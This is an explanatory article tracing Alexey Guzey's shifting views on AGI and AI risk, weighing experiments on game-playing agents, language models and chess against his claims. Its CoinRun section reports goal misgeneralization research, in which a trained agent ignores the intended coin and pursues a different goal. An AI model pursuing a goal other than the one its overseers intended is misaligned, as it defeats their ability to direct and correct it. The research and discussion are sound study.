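# Alexey Guzey's changing views on AI risk and AI progress

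## Who Alexey Guzey is and how his views changed from 2017 to 2024

Alexey Guzey is a Russian essayist and independent researcher who writes on his personal website about science, productivity and artificial intelligence (AI). According to the CV on the site, he studied economics at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow from 2014 to 2018 and then interviewed over 100 people in the life sciences about how their field is organised.

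He is best known for a critique of *Why We Sleep*, a bestseller by the Berkeley neuroscientist Matthew Walker. In November 2019 he published *Matthew Walker's "Why We Sleep" Is Riddled with Scientific and Factual Errors*, which checked the book's first chapter against the research literature and described five errors. Walker had written that routinely sleeping less than six or seven hours a night more than doubles the risk of cancer, but Guzey pointed to a review of 65 studies that found no such link. In *Is Matthew Walker's "Why We Sleep" Riddled with Scientific and Factual Errors* (2019), the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman found the arguments persuasive but said he had no knowledge of sleep research. Days later, in *"Why We Sleep" update*, he called the critique "careful and in many ways bulletproof". A commenter on that post with a doctorate from a sleep laboratory agreed that the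 book sounded poorly sourced but thought several of Guzey's objections were tendentious. In *Statistics as squid ink* (2020), Gelman and Guzey accused Walker of falsification because a graph in the book leaves out the one bar in the original that went against his argument. Berkeley disagreed, concluding in correspondence that Gelman reprinted in *Why We Sleep — a tale of institutional failure* (2020) that the missing bar made no appreciable difference and that nobody had removed it to alter the results.

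Guzey also founded New Science, a nonprofit that aimed to build new institutions of basic science and funded fellowships for young biologists. New Science (2021) reported raising more than $1.5 million. The tax filings in Grantable's *New Science Research Inc* show seven grants worth about $530,000 in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and total assets of $17,846 in 2024. They list Guzey as unpaid president, working five hours a week.

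### The sequence of his views

The main source for Guzey's thinking about AI is his long post *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*. He had planned to write about why he no longer believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Then he remembered that he had changed his mind about it "like 5 times" and wrote up the whole sequence instead.

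| Period | His view of AGI | What he credits for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Decades away | Courses in machine learning; a close look at game-playing systems |
| 2020 | Little thought about AI | A video criticising the language model GPT-3 |
| 2021 to mid-2022 | First doubts about his scepticism | A friend's questions; his own ignorance of the field |
| Late 2022 to mid-2023 | Imminent and dangerous | New AI models; talk with AI researchers |
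| From August 2023 | Loss of that belief | ChatGPT's failures to follow simple instructions |
| 2024 | An ordinary big technology; AGI perhaps not a coherent idea | Hardly using AI once he stopped coding |

In 2017 Guzey wanted to know how intelligence works, but machine learning disappointed him. He enrolled in a university course and dropped it almost immediately because it was mostly proofs. He watched a full set of Caltech lectures and experimented with reinforcement learning, in which a program gets better at earning a reward through trial and error. None of it seemed to him to be about learning in the ordinary sense. By the middle of the year he was convinced that AGI would come from still unknown methods inspired by neuroscience or biology, and would therefore take decades.

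Guzey calls this belief "one of the biggest reasons" that he went into biology and the institutions of basic science. If the missing ideas lay in biology, it made sense to look for them there, and there was time to improve the institutions in which biologists work. His account fits the timeline. In January 2018 he applied to master's programmes in neuroscience in Munich and Zurich, writing in his motivation letter that he wanted to understand "how intelligence arises". He began interviewing life scientists that August, and New Science followed in 2021. He wavered once, in 2019, when AI systems beat leading players of the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but the way they had won soon restored his scepticism.

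He gave AI little thought in 2020, but a video by Yannic Kilcher about GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), strengthened his existing opinion. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, and it is trained to predict text. Kilcher argued that GPT-3 stores its training text in those weights and fluently blends pieces of it back together, so what looks like thinking is often unnoticed recall.

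The first challenge to Guzey's dismissal of AI came in 2021, from a friend who stayed with him for several days and kept asking why he worked on scientific institutions when he could be working on AI. Guzey brushed the question off, though it was particularly awkward for him because his reason for being in biology depended on AGI being far away. Over the first half of 2022, he came to feel that he had dismissed AI while knowing very little about it. At a futurist conference that August, he met people who expected AGI in three to five years, and he found this "not entirely crazy".

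OpenAI's image generator DALL-E impressed him the same month, and early access to GPT-4 in November persuaded him that its successor would be AGI. He also concluded that research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, was in poor shape. By then he was dismissing anyone who did not expect AGI soon. Around this time Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, suggested to him that there might be a 20% chance that AGI "is not even a coherent concept". Guzey thought this was the most ridiculous thing he had ever heard, but by 2024 he almost held that position himself. In January 2023 he decided that OpenAI was going to be "the last company" and that he had to join it and work on alignment so that AGI or superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would not destroy the world.

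He lost this belief over the few months he spent around OpenAI in 2023. By August he could no longer picture a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He began to see the idea as "an incredibly good meme", comparable to the prophecies of doomsday cults, and he says he lost interest in working on alignment in September. In 2024 AI felt to him like any other big technology, and he spent most of his time studying physics, reading history and writing.

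Guzey's 2024 position combines forecasts about AGI with doubts about the concept itself. He agrees with the economist Tyler Cowen that strong AI will come but AGI will not arrive for decades, and he adds that work on neural networks brings AGI closer only indirectly. These forecasts presuppose that AGI is something definite that could arrive. Yet he also writes that he cannot say whether AGI is a coherent concept, and that he does not think general intelligence exists. In his view, intelligence is the ability to solve specific problems, so it is always tied to a context and nobody can "solve" it in general. Progress in AI could refute the forecast that AGI is decades away, but it would do much less to refute a claim that the term has no clear meaning.

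In a comment that Guzey printed under the post, the blogger Alvaro De Menard objected to the denial of general intelligence. He pointed out that humans build rockets and write software, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for either. Guzey conflates two claims. De Menard's objection is a strong reply to the claim that human ability is a bundle of narrow skills, but a weaker reply to the more limited claim that there may be no single ingredient called intelligence for engineers to isolate and increase.

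### How reliable the account is

Guzey wrote the post after his last change of mind, and his account reflects the view he held by then. The list on his homepage dates it to 9 August 2024, when he had been a sceptic again for about a year. He calls his forecasts of December 2022 "insane, in retrospect". He presents a chess experiment from the same autumn as a result he should have taken more seriously, since it supported his earlier intuitions. He also portrays the friends who doubted him in 2022 and 2023 favourably. If he had written the same history in January 2023, he would probably have said that he had wasted five years on the wrong opinion.

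On the other hand, much of what he reports is unflattering, which is some reason to believe it. While he was alarmed about AI, he remembered how persuasive Kilcher's video had been and thought of rewatching it to check its arguments. The prospect of having been wrong made him anxious, so he put it off until late 2023, after he had stopped worrying about AGI. In January 2023 Zhengdong Wang argued to him that transformative AI would be very hard to achieve, and Guzey resolved never to speak to him again. He later found Wang's essay on the subject with Arjun Ramani excellent, and Wang gave him feedback on the post. In March 2023 Guzey found Cowen's essay on existential risk "incredibly sensible" but didn't change what he did. So the post is fairly good evidence of what he believed and when, but weaker evidence that the reasons he lists changed his mind, because by his own account he avoided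 or ignored good counterarguments until his mood had already changed.

Few outside documents exist to check Guzey's post against. Foresight Institute's undated profile, *Alexey Guzey*, describes him as working on New Science, tinkering with GPT-3 at weekends and thinking about the effects of advanced machine learning, "both positive and negative". That fits the period of his first doubts. His curriculum vitae lists a deep learning course under a degree that ended in 2018, but his post puts a deep learning class in 2019. The difference is minor and may not be a mistake, but it suggests treating the post's year headings as approximate.

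Guzey's retrospective does not fully match what he wrote in autumn 2023. In the retrospective, he writes that by September he had "totally lost interest" in working on alignment and had begun an essay about it. In that essay, *Is AI alignment on track?*, published in October, he says "I love alignment" and that he is not bashing the field, having spent most of the year on it. He also asks whether progress in alignment might cause a fast takeoff, which he says in the retrospective he had been unable to imagine since August. The two texts can be reconciled, since a person may be fond of a field without wanting to work in it. The essay is also half joking, so he may be using the takeoff question to tease alignment researchers with their own premises. Or he may have lost his belief more slowly than he remembered a year later, and added the clean monthly steps afterwards. The October essay was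 written at the time, so it is somewhat better evidence for the dates.

One of the three reasons Guzey gives for dismissing his current views is that he has done very little technical work in machine learning, neuroscience or any other field. This is a fair reason to doubt his authority, but it applies equally to his alarm in 2022, when he used the same fact as a reason to give up his scepticism.

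He also wonders whether he became a sceptic to cope with failing to join an AGI company. He spent those months of 2023 "hanging out" at OpenAI and "got kicked out in October", for reasons he does not give. By his own account, he became a sceptic in August, two months before he was kicked out, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. He had been trying to get into OpenAI since the start of the year, so he may have been disappointed well before October. The October essay also leaves some doubt about his chronology.

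The last reason is that he dislikes doing work that someone else could do. He became interested in AI before ChatGPT made it fashionable, and once the field became crowded, he may have convinced himself it was unpromising because he saw no way to make a major contribution. This fits his drift away in 2024 better than his break in August 2023. The growing crowd did not put him off at first, since he committed to alignment in January 2023, after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

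All three reasons affect how much to trust Guzey's claims when they rest only on his judgement, such as his feeling that AI had become an ordinary technology. They matter little for claims about what a neural network did in a published experiment, because others can check those. He promised to add later changes of mind to the post, but in April 2026 it still ended with 2024.

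## Experiments that shaped his view of neural networks

Nearly all the research that moved Guzey first away from AI and then towards it concerns generalization, which means performing well on cases unlike those in the training data. He kept asking whether a neural network that does something well understands what it is doing, and his answer changed over the years.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map that each can see only in part. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to predict what people did in recorded games, then improved by reinforcement learning in a "league" of rival versions of itself. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, each version went through up to 200 years of play in two weeks. AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz,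 five games to none each.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) puts the length of a game at about 20,000 moves, compared with 40 in chess and 150 in Go. Players also have to infer what their enemies are doing. OpenAI trained its system, OpenAI Five, without human games, by having it play itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years. In April 2019 it won two straight games against OG, the reigning world champions, in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

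These wins made Guzey somewhat more optimistic about AGI until he watched a long analysis of AlphaStar by Alex007, a Ukrainian mathematician and StarCraft broadcaster. The video persuaded him that AlphaStar constantly made stupid strategic decisions and won through superhuman reaction time and control of individual units. He came to think the same of OpenAI Five, and quotes the AI researcher Sherjil Ozair, who wrote that it had learned "fragile one-trick policies".

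For the January version of AlphaStar, this suspicion was reasonable. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, but DeepMind clarified a few days later that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than either professional's, and bursts matter most when armies fight. DeepMind still concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions. Its main evidence was a second version that had to move a camera around the map as people do, and that rated almost as high as the original on an internal leaderboard, which measured agents against other agents. A prototype of the camera version, trained for only seven days, lost to MaNa.

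The later version of AlphaStar is harder to explain by speed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in October 2019, describes a version whose peak action rates were well below those of human players, under conditions that a professional player had approved. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. In a simplified set-up, agents with a lower limit on actions played worse, but so did agents with a higher one, which would be surprising if speed alone explained AlphaStar's success. The agents with the higher limit may have spent their training refining small-scale tactics and learned fewer strategies.

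A cap on the number of clicks, however, does not limit their accuracy. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study its habits, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly measure how easily repeated play could exploit it. OpenAI Five faced something closer to that test when OpenAI opened it to the public for several days. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, though a few teams found ways to beat it. A fragile policy that relied on a single trick would be unlikely to achieve that record. Guzey was probably right that both systems relied on mechanical skill and had strange gaps in their play, but his phrase "0 strategic depth" goes well beyond the evidence.

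His favourite example of such a gap is that AlphaStar sometimes attacked rocks instead of enemy units. People occasionally do this by misclicking. AlphaStar copied the mistake from the human games it was trained on and, Guzey writes, "never unlearned it" even when it was playing only against itself. The example shows that the network imitated an action regardless of whether there was a reason for it. It is weaker evidence that the network couldn't have learned better. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues describe, the agent received a penalty throughout reinforcement learning whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the network that imitated people. DeepMind used the penalty because an agent exploring at random would almost never find a strategy thousands of steps long. But the penalty also preserves harmless bad habits, since attacking some rocks rarely decides a game.

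Guzey also accuses DeepMind of having "literally lied" about how AlphaStar saw the map. This is wrong for the version that beat TLO and MaNa, because DeepMind stated in January that this version read the visible units directly from the game without moving a camera, "effectively playing with a zoomed out view".

He has a better case about the October version. In its second announcement, DeepMind (2019) wrote that AlphaStar now had the same kind of constraints as people, including "viewing the world through a camera", and the gaming site Rock Paper Shotgun reported a camera limit similar to a human player's. The scientific paper describes a looser limit. The agent received a list of all observable units, though some details of off-camera enemy units were missing. It could order any of its own units to any location on the map, even when those units were off camera. A unit had to be in view only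 if the agent was targeting it. A human player can't play this way. The announcement was therefore misleading on a point that matters for judging the result, but "lied" is too strong, because Vinyals and colleagues describe the arrangement in the main text of their paper.

Guzey then infers that DeepMind must have been unable to train a network to use a limited view, and that this "points to some severe NN limitations". The January camera version is evidence against this inference. It could observe and act only on what was on the screen, but it still came close to the unrestricted agent in DeepMind's own ratings.

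### GPT-3 and its training text

Guzey found a more general version of the same complaint in Yannic Kilcher's 2020 video. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported that the model could add numbers, unscramble words and do other tasks after seeing a few examples. Kilcher thought much of this was memorization that OpenAI had failed to detect.

OpenAI had searched the training text for its three-digit addition problems and found fewer than 1% of them. This doesn't fully answer Kilcher, because a search for sums written one way will miss the same sums in a table. But OpenAI also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall.

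Chess allows a cleaner test, because a game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. Adam Karvonen trained a small language model on only the written moves of five million games. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), he reports that it learned to play at a rating of about 1300, the level of a casual club player. He then used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect specific information in a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the positions of the pieces, although nobody had shown the model a board, and estimate the players' skill. A model that only stored fragments of games would not need to track the board, so Kilcher's description is too simple, at least for this network.

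Researchers had offered the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models as evidence that the models understand the rules or draw on expert knowledge. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million weights, only on pairs of a chess position and its best move. KinGPT beat ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 600 checkmate puzzles, and it beat the 4-billion-weight C1-4B on puzzles with 20 different themes. If a network with less than a hundredth of the weights does better without any training in language, puzzle scores can't support the conclusion that the language models understand the rules or use expert knowledge.

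A comment in Guzey's appendix, by the pseudonymous writer Teortaxes, takes a more defensible position than Kilcher's. Teortaxes wrote that language models can generalize, but that the hypothesis that an answer was in the training data "keeps being unreasonably powerful". That hypothesis is worth checking for each impressive result, but it can't explain all of them. As of 2026, AI models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and whose solutions were not in any training data.

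### The chess test with Jacob Buckman

By autumn 2022 Guzey had come to the opposite view, that neural networks could learn what it means to be a good chess player. He and the AI researcher Jacob Buckman designed an experiment to test this. They would train a network to imitate players with Elo ratings of 1000, 1100 and 1200, telling it which rating it was imitating, and then ask it to play like someone rated 1300.

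Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A player rated 1300 should therefore score about 64% against one rated 1200, so the experiment required only a modest improvement.

The training data do not determine how a network will respond to this request. It might learn three separate styles of play, one for each label, and have no basis for choosing moves when given a fourth. Or it might learn what changes between 1000 and 1200, such as fewer blunders and longer plans, and extend that change to 1300. Both networks could predict the recorded games equally well, but only the second would have learned something about chess strength in general, and success at 1300 would be a sign of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about systems that take a desired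 score as an input: the training objective does not constrain what they do when that score is far above any in the data.

Guzey expected the network to manage "somewhat well" and Buckman expected it to fail. Guzey left after a few weeks because friends in alignment convinced him that it was wrong to do research that might make AI more capable. Buckman finished the project alone. Guzey reports that Buckman was "totally right" and that the network had learned nothing general about what a given rating means. Guzey says Buckman published the work, but it isn't among the posts in Buckman's newsletter, *As Clay Awakens*. Guzey gives no figures for the size of the network, the number of games or the strength it reached.

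Those details matter because the network may fail such a test simply by ignoring the rating. *ChessGPT* (2023) found that giving its language models players' ratings barely changed their choice of moves. If Buckman's network played much the same at 1000 and at 1200, its failure at 1300 would be little evidence about extrapolation. The failure would support Guzey's later view much more strongly if the network had accurately imitated all three levels before it.

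Other networks have done something similar. The system in *Decision Transformer* (2021) learns from recorded play labelled with the score that followed, and on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, asking it for a score above the best in the data produced higher scores. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the outcome depends on the data and the design. When asked for unrealistically high scores, one type of network kept performing well if it had learned from fairly good examples, but quickly got worse if most of the examples were poor. Buckman's result therefore doesn't show that neural networks in general can't do this.

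A chess network can even outplay everyone it learned from without modeling what a stronger player would do. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks of 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess, leaving out all games by players above a chosen rating. They gave the networks no ratings, rules or board positions. The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

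The explanation is a kind of majority vote. A network that copies its training data perfectly learns the average of the players' move probabilities in each position, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be better than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove that beating the best player requires something more, and they achieve it by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the network chooses among likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the players did. Near 0, it almost always plays the most popular one. If each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise errs in a different way, the right move is the most popular, so at a low temperature the network plays it nearly every time.

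This result is compatible with Buckman's because the two experiments test different abilities. Zhang and colleagues' networks didn't have to work out how a better player would move, since the good moves were already in the data and voting only removed the mistakes around them. But a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues connect this with a lack of diversity in its data, since voting removes mistakes only when players make different ones.

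Their finding also means Guzey's experiment needed a control. At a low temperature, a network asked to play at 1200 might well reach 1300 by voting alone. To show that it had learned what strength is, it would have to play better when asked for 1300 than for 1200 at the same temperature.

Guzey was right to regret dismissing the chess result, especially since he had predicted the opposite. But he now draws more from it than one such experiment can support. Buckman also drew a large conclusion, telling Guzey that superintelligence would need new theoretical breakthroughs. In April 2023, Buckman published the essay *We Aren't Close To Creating A Rapidly Self-Improving AI*.

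### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In late 2022, Guzey saw another experiment in which a network behaved oddly in situations unlike its training, and this time he was alarmed. The experiment appeared in *We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment*, one of Robert Miles's videos about AI safety. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the goal that training rewards and the goal that the trained system pursues.

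The experiment, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, used a platform game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved the coin and let the trained agent play without further learning. It still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal.

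In training, the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued "get the coin" or "go to the end", so nothing in its experience favoured the goal its designers intended. When the researchers put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. This fix was easy once the researchers knew which two goals to separate. With a more complicated task they might not know, and the agent's good performance in training would not reveal the problem.

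Guzey says the video finally convinced him that AI is an existential danger, because the setting seemed fairly realistic and the consequences "extremely direct" and apocalyptic. The experiment supports his premise that a system can earn full reward and still learn the wrong goal, but not his conclusion that the result would be catastrophic. An agent that runs past a coin is harmless, and his conclusion requires further assumptions about how powerful AI systems will become and whether people could correct them.

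In both the chess and CoinRun experiments, the training data fitted more than one rule, and researchers had to test the network on something new to find out which one it had learned. Within a few months, Guzey dismissed the chess result and changed his life because of the CoinRun result. Yet he had reason to consider them together, because the fear that CoinRun inspired depends on skills carrying over to new situations when goals do not, and the chess network was a small example of a skill that failed to carry over.

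### The dispute over general intelligence

In 2024 Guzey went beyond criticizing neural networks and denied that anyone has general intelligence. He argues that intelligence only solves specific problems, so DeepMind's founding ambition to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else is meaningless.

The inference is faulty because an ability can be general even though people only ever use it on particular cases. Someone who has learned to add, for example, can do sums they have never seen. De Menard's examples of rockets and computer code are also of this kind, since evolution prepared nobody for either. He finds that writing code "feels like the most natural thing in the world".

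Guzey could answer that no individual human does rocket science from scratch. It took writing, mathematics and centuries of accumulated work, which an engineer spends years absorbing. So although evolution did not prepare people for rocketry, it is well within an engineer's own training. This is a fair point against the picture of a lone mind that can do anything. But the generality De Menard is pointing to lies in the capacity to learn. The same kind of brain can absorb rocketry, law or music, and most of what it learns is recent on an evolutionary scale.

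Guzey's conclusion is also in some tension with the evidence that led him to it. He complained that AlphaStar didn't "get" StarCraft and that the chess network hadn't learned what strength is. In both cases he was comparing a network that has picked up a narrow skill with a person who understands the matter more broadly. If people too have only a collection of abilities for specific problems, the networks differ from them only in degree, and the rocks and the failed request for 1300 show less than he thinks.

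Guzey reprints a passage from the AI researcher François Chollet that could resolve this difficulty. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a system turns the information it has into an ability to deal with future situations. By this definition, intelligence can be more or less general, people have a good deal of it, and a program that needs up to 200 years of play to learn one game has much less, however well it plays. Chollet adds that the ratio has an upper limit, since no system can do better than perfect conversion, and that beyond some point a very intelligent system has to wait for new information. Chollet's account lets Guzey concede De Menard's point about people while keeping the most plausible part of his own position, his doubt that solving intelligence would solve everything else.

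## His own use of AI models and his forecasts

Guzey's opinion of AI also rose and fell with his experience of using the models. He calls his own usage "the single biggest datapoint" behind his scepticism in 2024, ahead of any experiment.

### From DALL-E to zero minutes a day

When he tried DALL-E in August 2022, he felt that human artists and designers were finished and that everyone else soon would be. In October he and the programmer Nate Sesti built a writing tool on top of GPT-3, which produced a significant part of three of his blog posts. He later noticed that GPT-3 had helped only with the "funny nonsense" in them and failed whenever he wanted something serious. He had been using the tool for comic writing, where false or pointless sentences do little harm and may even make the piece funnier.

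He cried when he first used an early version of GPT-4 that November, and felt that it was about to replace him. He had been working with GPT-3 only weeks before, and seeing the improvement all at once helps explain why he believed the next model, GPT-5, would be AGI.

In May and June 2023 he repeatedly told ChatGPT to keep trying after failing until it had completed the task, but he could not get it to do so. He concluded that LLMs have "absolutely no idea what's being asked of them" and are "yapping Chinese rooms". The phrase alludes to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which someone in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker.

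This conclusion goes further than the failure supports. A model might understand an instruction and still be unable to follow it over many steps, much as a person can understand the words "stay calm" and panic anyway. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to predict text and then to give answers that people liked, and neither does much to reward persistence at a long task.

By 2024 he had drawn a broader theory from his own experience, which distinguished work that resembles the training data from work that does not. He had used GPT-4 "religiously" while he was coding every day, and not at all once he stopped coding. He thought LLMs were very useful for coding and for routine prose that nobody should be writing anyway, but "not at all useful" for research, learning a subject deeply or serious writing. He began calling them "verbally fluent databases". He also agreed with Max Shirokawa's remark that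 they have high crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge) and very low fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems).

His change of habits is weak support for this theory. It shows that he found GPT-4 useful for coding, but he mentions no sustained attempt to use it for the physics and history he was studying that year, so it doesn't show that he tried it on research and found it useless. In an appendix he reprints a passage by Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher who had used LLMs for at least a few hours a week over the previous year. Carlini judged himself at least 50% faster at writing code, including code for his research, and listed 50 conversations that had helped him. So "not at all useful" was already too strong in 2024, at least for research that depends on programming.

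### The forecasts of December 2022

A month after he first saw GPT-4, Guzey wrote down some private predictions, mainly that the world would be unrecognizable by 2031. He also expected to use GPT-4 for at least 30 minutes a day from its release, along with several AI-based apps for tasks such as writing. In January 2023, he wrote in a note on why he would not work on AI products that "everything that could happen will happen in 10 years".

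When Guzey scored his forecasts in mid-2024, he treated the one about his own AI use as the most important. GPT-4 had been out for almost a year and a half, and his median use was zero minutes a day. AI features in products he already used, such as Google Docs, only annoyed him.

Guzey was rather hard on himself. His prediction about GPT-4's release in March 2023 was correct for a while if some of his daily coding fell in the months after the release. His forecast for 2031 was still years from its date when he called it "insane" in 2024, and he had little basis for doing so beyond his feeling that AI had become ordinary. The forecast looks less insane at the end of 2026 than it did then.

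His belief that GPT-5 would be AGI is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and one of the professors who coined the term "AGI" said GPT-5 Pro was still nowhere near it, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*. Yet in January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog an essay by the writer Robin Sloan, *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*. In the quoted passage, Sloan argues that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo did what their makers had trained them to do, whereas language models turned out to have a vast range of other uses (Willison, 2026). By that standard, a model well before GPT-5 might qualify. Nobody can settle whether Guzey's forecast came true until people agree on what AGI is, which was his own complaint in 2024.

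*GPT-4 prediction* made the opposite forecast, that GPT-4 would not be very useful and that people would use it much as they used OpenAI's existing products. This described Guzey's own use in 2024 much better than his forecast did. It was a poor forecast about everyone else, since ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and its variants, soon had hundreds of millions of users. A person's usage is good evidence of whether a tool suits that person's work, but it is little evidence of what the tool can do for others and almost none of what its successors can do.

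Guzey's forecasts were not unusual for the time. *2023 in AI predictions* includes Roko Mijic's estimate that AIs would completely outperform humans on all tasks in about ten years, and another forecast that gave even odds that a 2030 language model would beat the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego at proving randomly chosen theorems. Other people's views also swung back and forth. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a period of scepticism about early AGI followed in 2025, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly predicted that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

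### Trick questions

In 2024 Guzey backed up his low opinion of LLMs with questions that a child could answer but the models got wrong. One was whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and models of the time often chose 9.11. Another was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and models often answered two instead of three.

The usual explanation for the strawberry mistake is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into chunks before a model processes it. A model may receive "strawberry" as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number, so it has no direct access to the letters. To count the r's, it must have learned how each chunk is spelled, and it must add up the r's across the chunks. If it first writes the word out one letter at a time, each letter is its own chunk and counting is easy. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought.

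The tokenizer explains less about 9.11, because the model does receive the digits. A more likely cause is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a lot of text, such as software version numbers or the numbered sections of a book.

Guzey had heard about tokenizers and chain of thought, but he still took the models' mistakes to mean that what neural networks do is "not at all what we consider to be thinking or reasoning". However, a mistake caused by the tokenizer is evidence about the form in which the model receives text, and little or no evidence about its reasoning.

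He had a stronger example in the same list: "You open a door and win a Ferrari! Should you switch door?" The question resembles the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching. Here the contestant has already won, so switching would be foolish. A model that recommends switching has matched the question to the puzzle and reproduced the usual solution, even though the question is different. A verbally fluent database would make this kind of error, and the tokenizer doesn't cause it.

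Current reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought before they answer, get both the decimal and strawberry questions right. But in January 2026, some people who used LLMs every day for programming were still running into elementary mistakes.

### The two satires

Guzey had made fun of this way of judging machines two years earlier in *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), which he also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its narrator has been on a plane and found it "nothing special". He says planes are only "artificial flight" machines, while birds are the only known "general flight" machines. He points out that no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does. He answers the objection that this has nothing to do with flight by saying that height and speed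 are mere benchmarks and that performance in the real world is what counts. He concludes that pigeons can keep their jobs carrying messages, and may even retrain to supervise planes, and he cannot see how planes could change war, business or travel.

Everything the narrator says about goats is true, and it doesn't matter, because planes changed war and travel through the things they do well.

In *If the moon doesn't need gravity, why do we?* (2022), Guzey mocks the claim that a machine needs a true understanding of the world to be intelligent. The narrator asserts that nobody could walk without a correct model of gravity, then cites evidence that many people, who can presumably walk, lack one. In a survey of 2,200 Americans, 26% were wrong about whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun around the Earth, and the narrator reports this as proof that virtually nobody gets it wrong. He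 does the same with a 1985 study by Halloun and Hestenes, in which 82% of college physics students believed, before instruction, that an object's own properties affect how it falls in a vacuum. The essay ends with five postscripts that contradict one another about which parts GPT-3 wrote.

The trick questions of 2024 resemble the planes narrator's reasoning. Counting the letters in "strawberry" has little to do with proving a theorem, just as throwing a goat has little to do with crossing the Atlantic. The moon essay can serve as an answer to the Chinese room argument. If people get around well with false beliefs about gravity, competence can't require the kind of understanding that Guzey later found missing in ChatGPT.

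He could still have defended the trick questions in 2024. Engineers know how a plane flies, so they learn nothing new from its failure with goats. Nobody knows in the same detail how an LLM arrives at an answer, and the Ferrari question is a clue that it sometimes retrieves one. The trick questions also test careful reading, which is part of nearly all intellectual work, while goats are irrelevant to air travel.

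Another difference between the surveys in the moon essay and ChatGPT's failures supports his argument. The physics students could move about and catch things but gave a false account of falling, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 could presumably have explained what it means to keep trying but did not do it. We usually take a person's ability to say something as a sign that they understand it. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen points out that we assume someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain, and she argues that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Keyon Vafa says in the same article that the field has no consensus on what understanding would mean for an AI system.

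The planes essay is consistent with part of Guzey's position in 2024. Planes never became general flight machines, and he was saying that AI would be an important technology without becoming AGI. He repeated the narrator's mistake only when he inferred from neural networks' failures at the time that they were useless for research and were hardly getting anyone closer to AGI.

### His return to AGI in 2025

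Guzey has since changed his mind again. He wrote *Why I believe in AGI (again)* around the middle of 2025, after returning to work at OpenAI that January. On his homepage, he lists it first among his essays on AI and describes 2023 and 2024 as years in "the intellectual wilderness".

Guzey changed his mind because of a logic puzzle he had saved as an example of how stupid LLMs are. In September 2024, the AI researcher François Fleuret made fun of OpenAI's o1 for missing the puzzle's trivial solution. In April 2025, Guzey tried the puzzle on the newer o3, which made the same mistake but found the answer when he asked it to read the question more carefully. He concluded that the model had been able to understand the puzzle but had not been paying attention. The second attempt was not a clean test, because asking the model to reread the question hints that there is a catch. Still, a database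 containing only the standard answer to the standard puzzle could not have given a better answer the second time.

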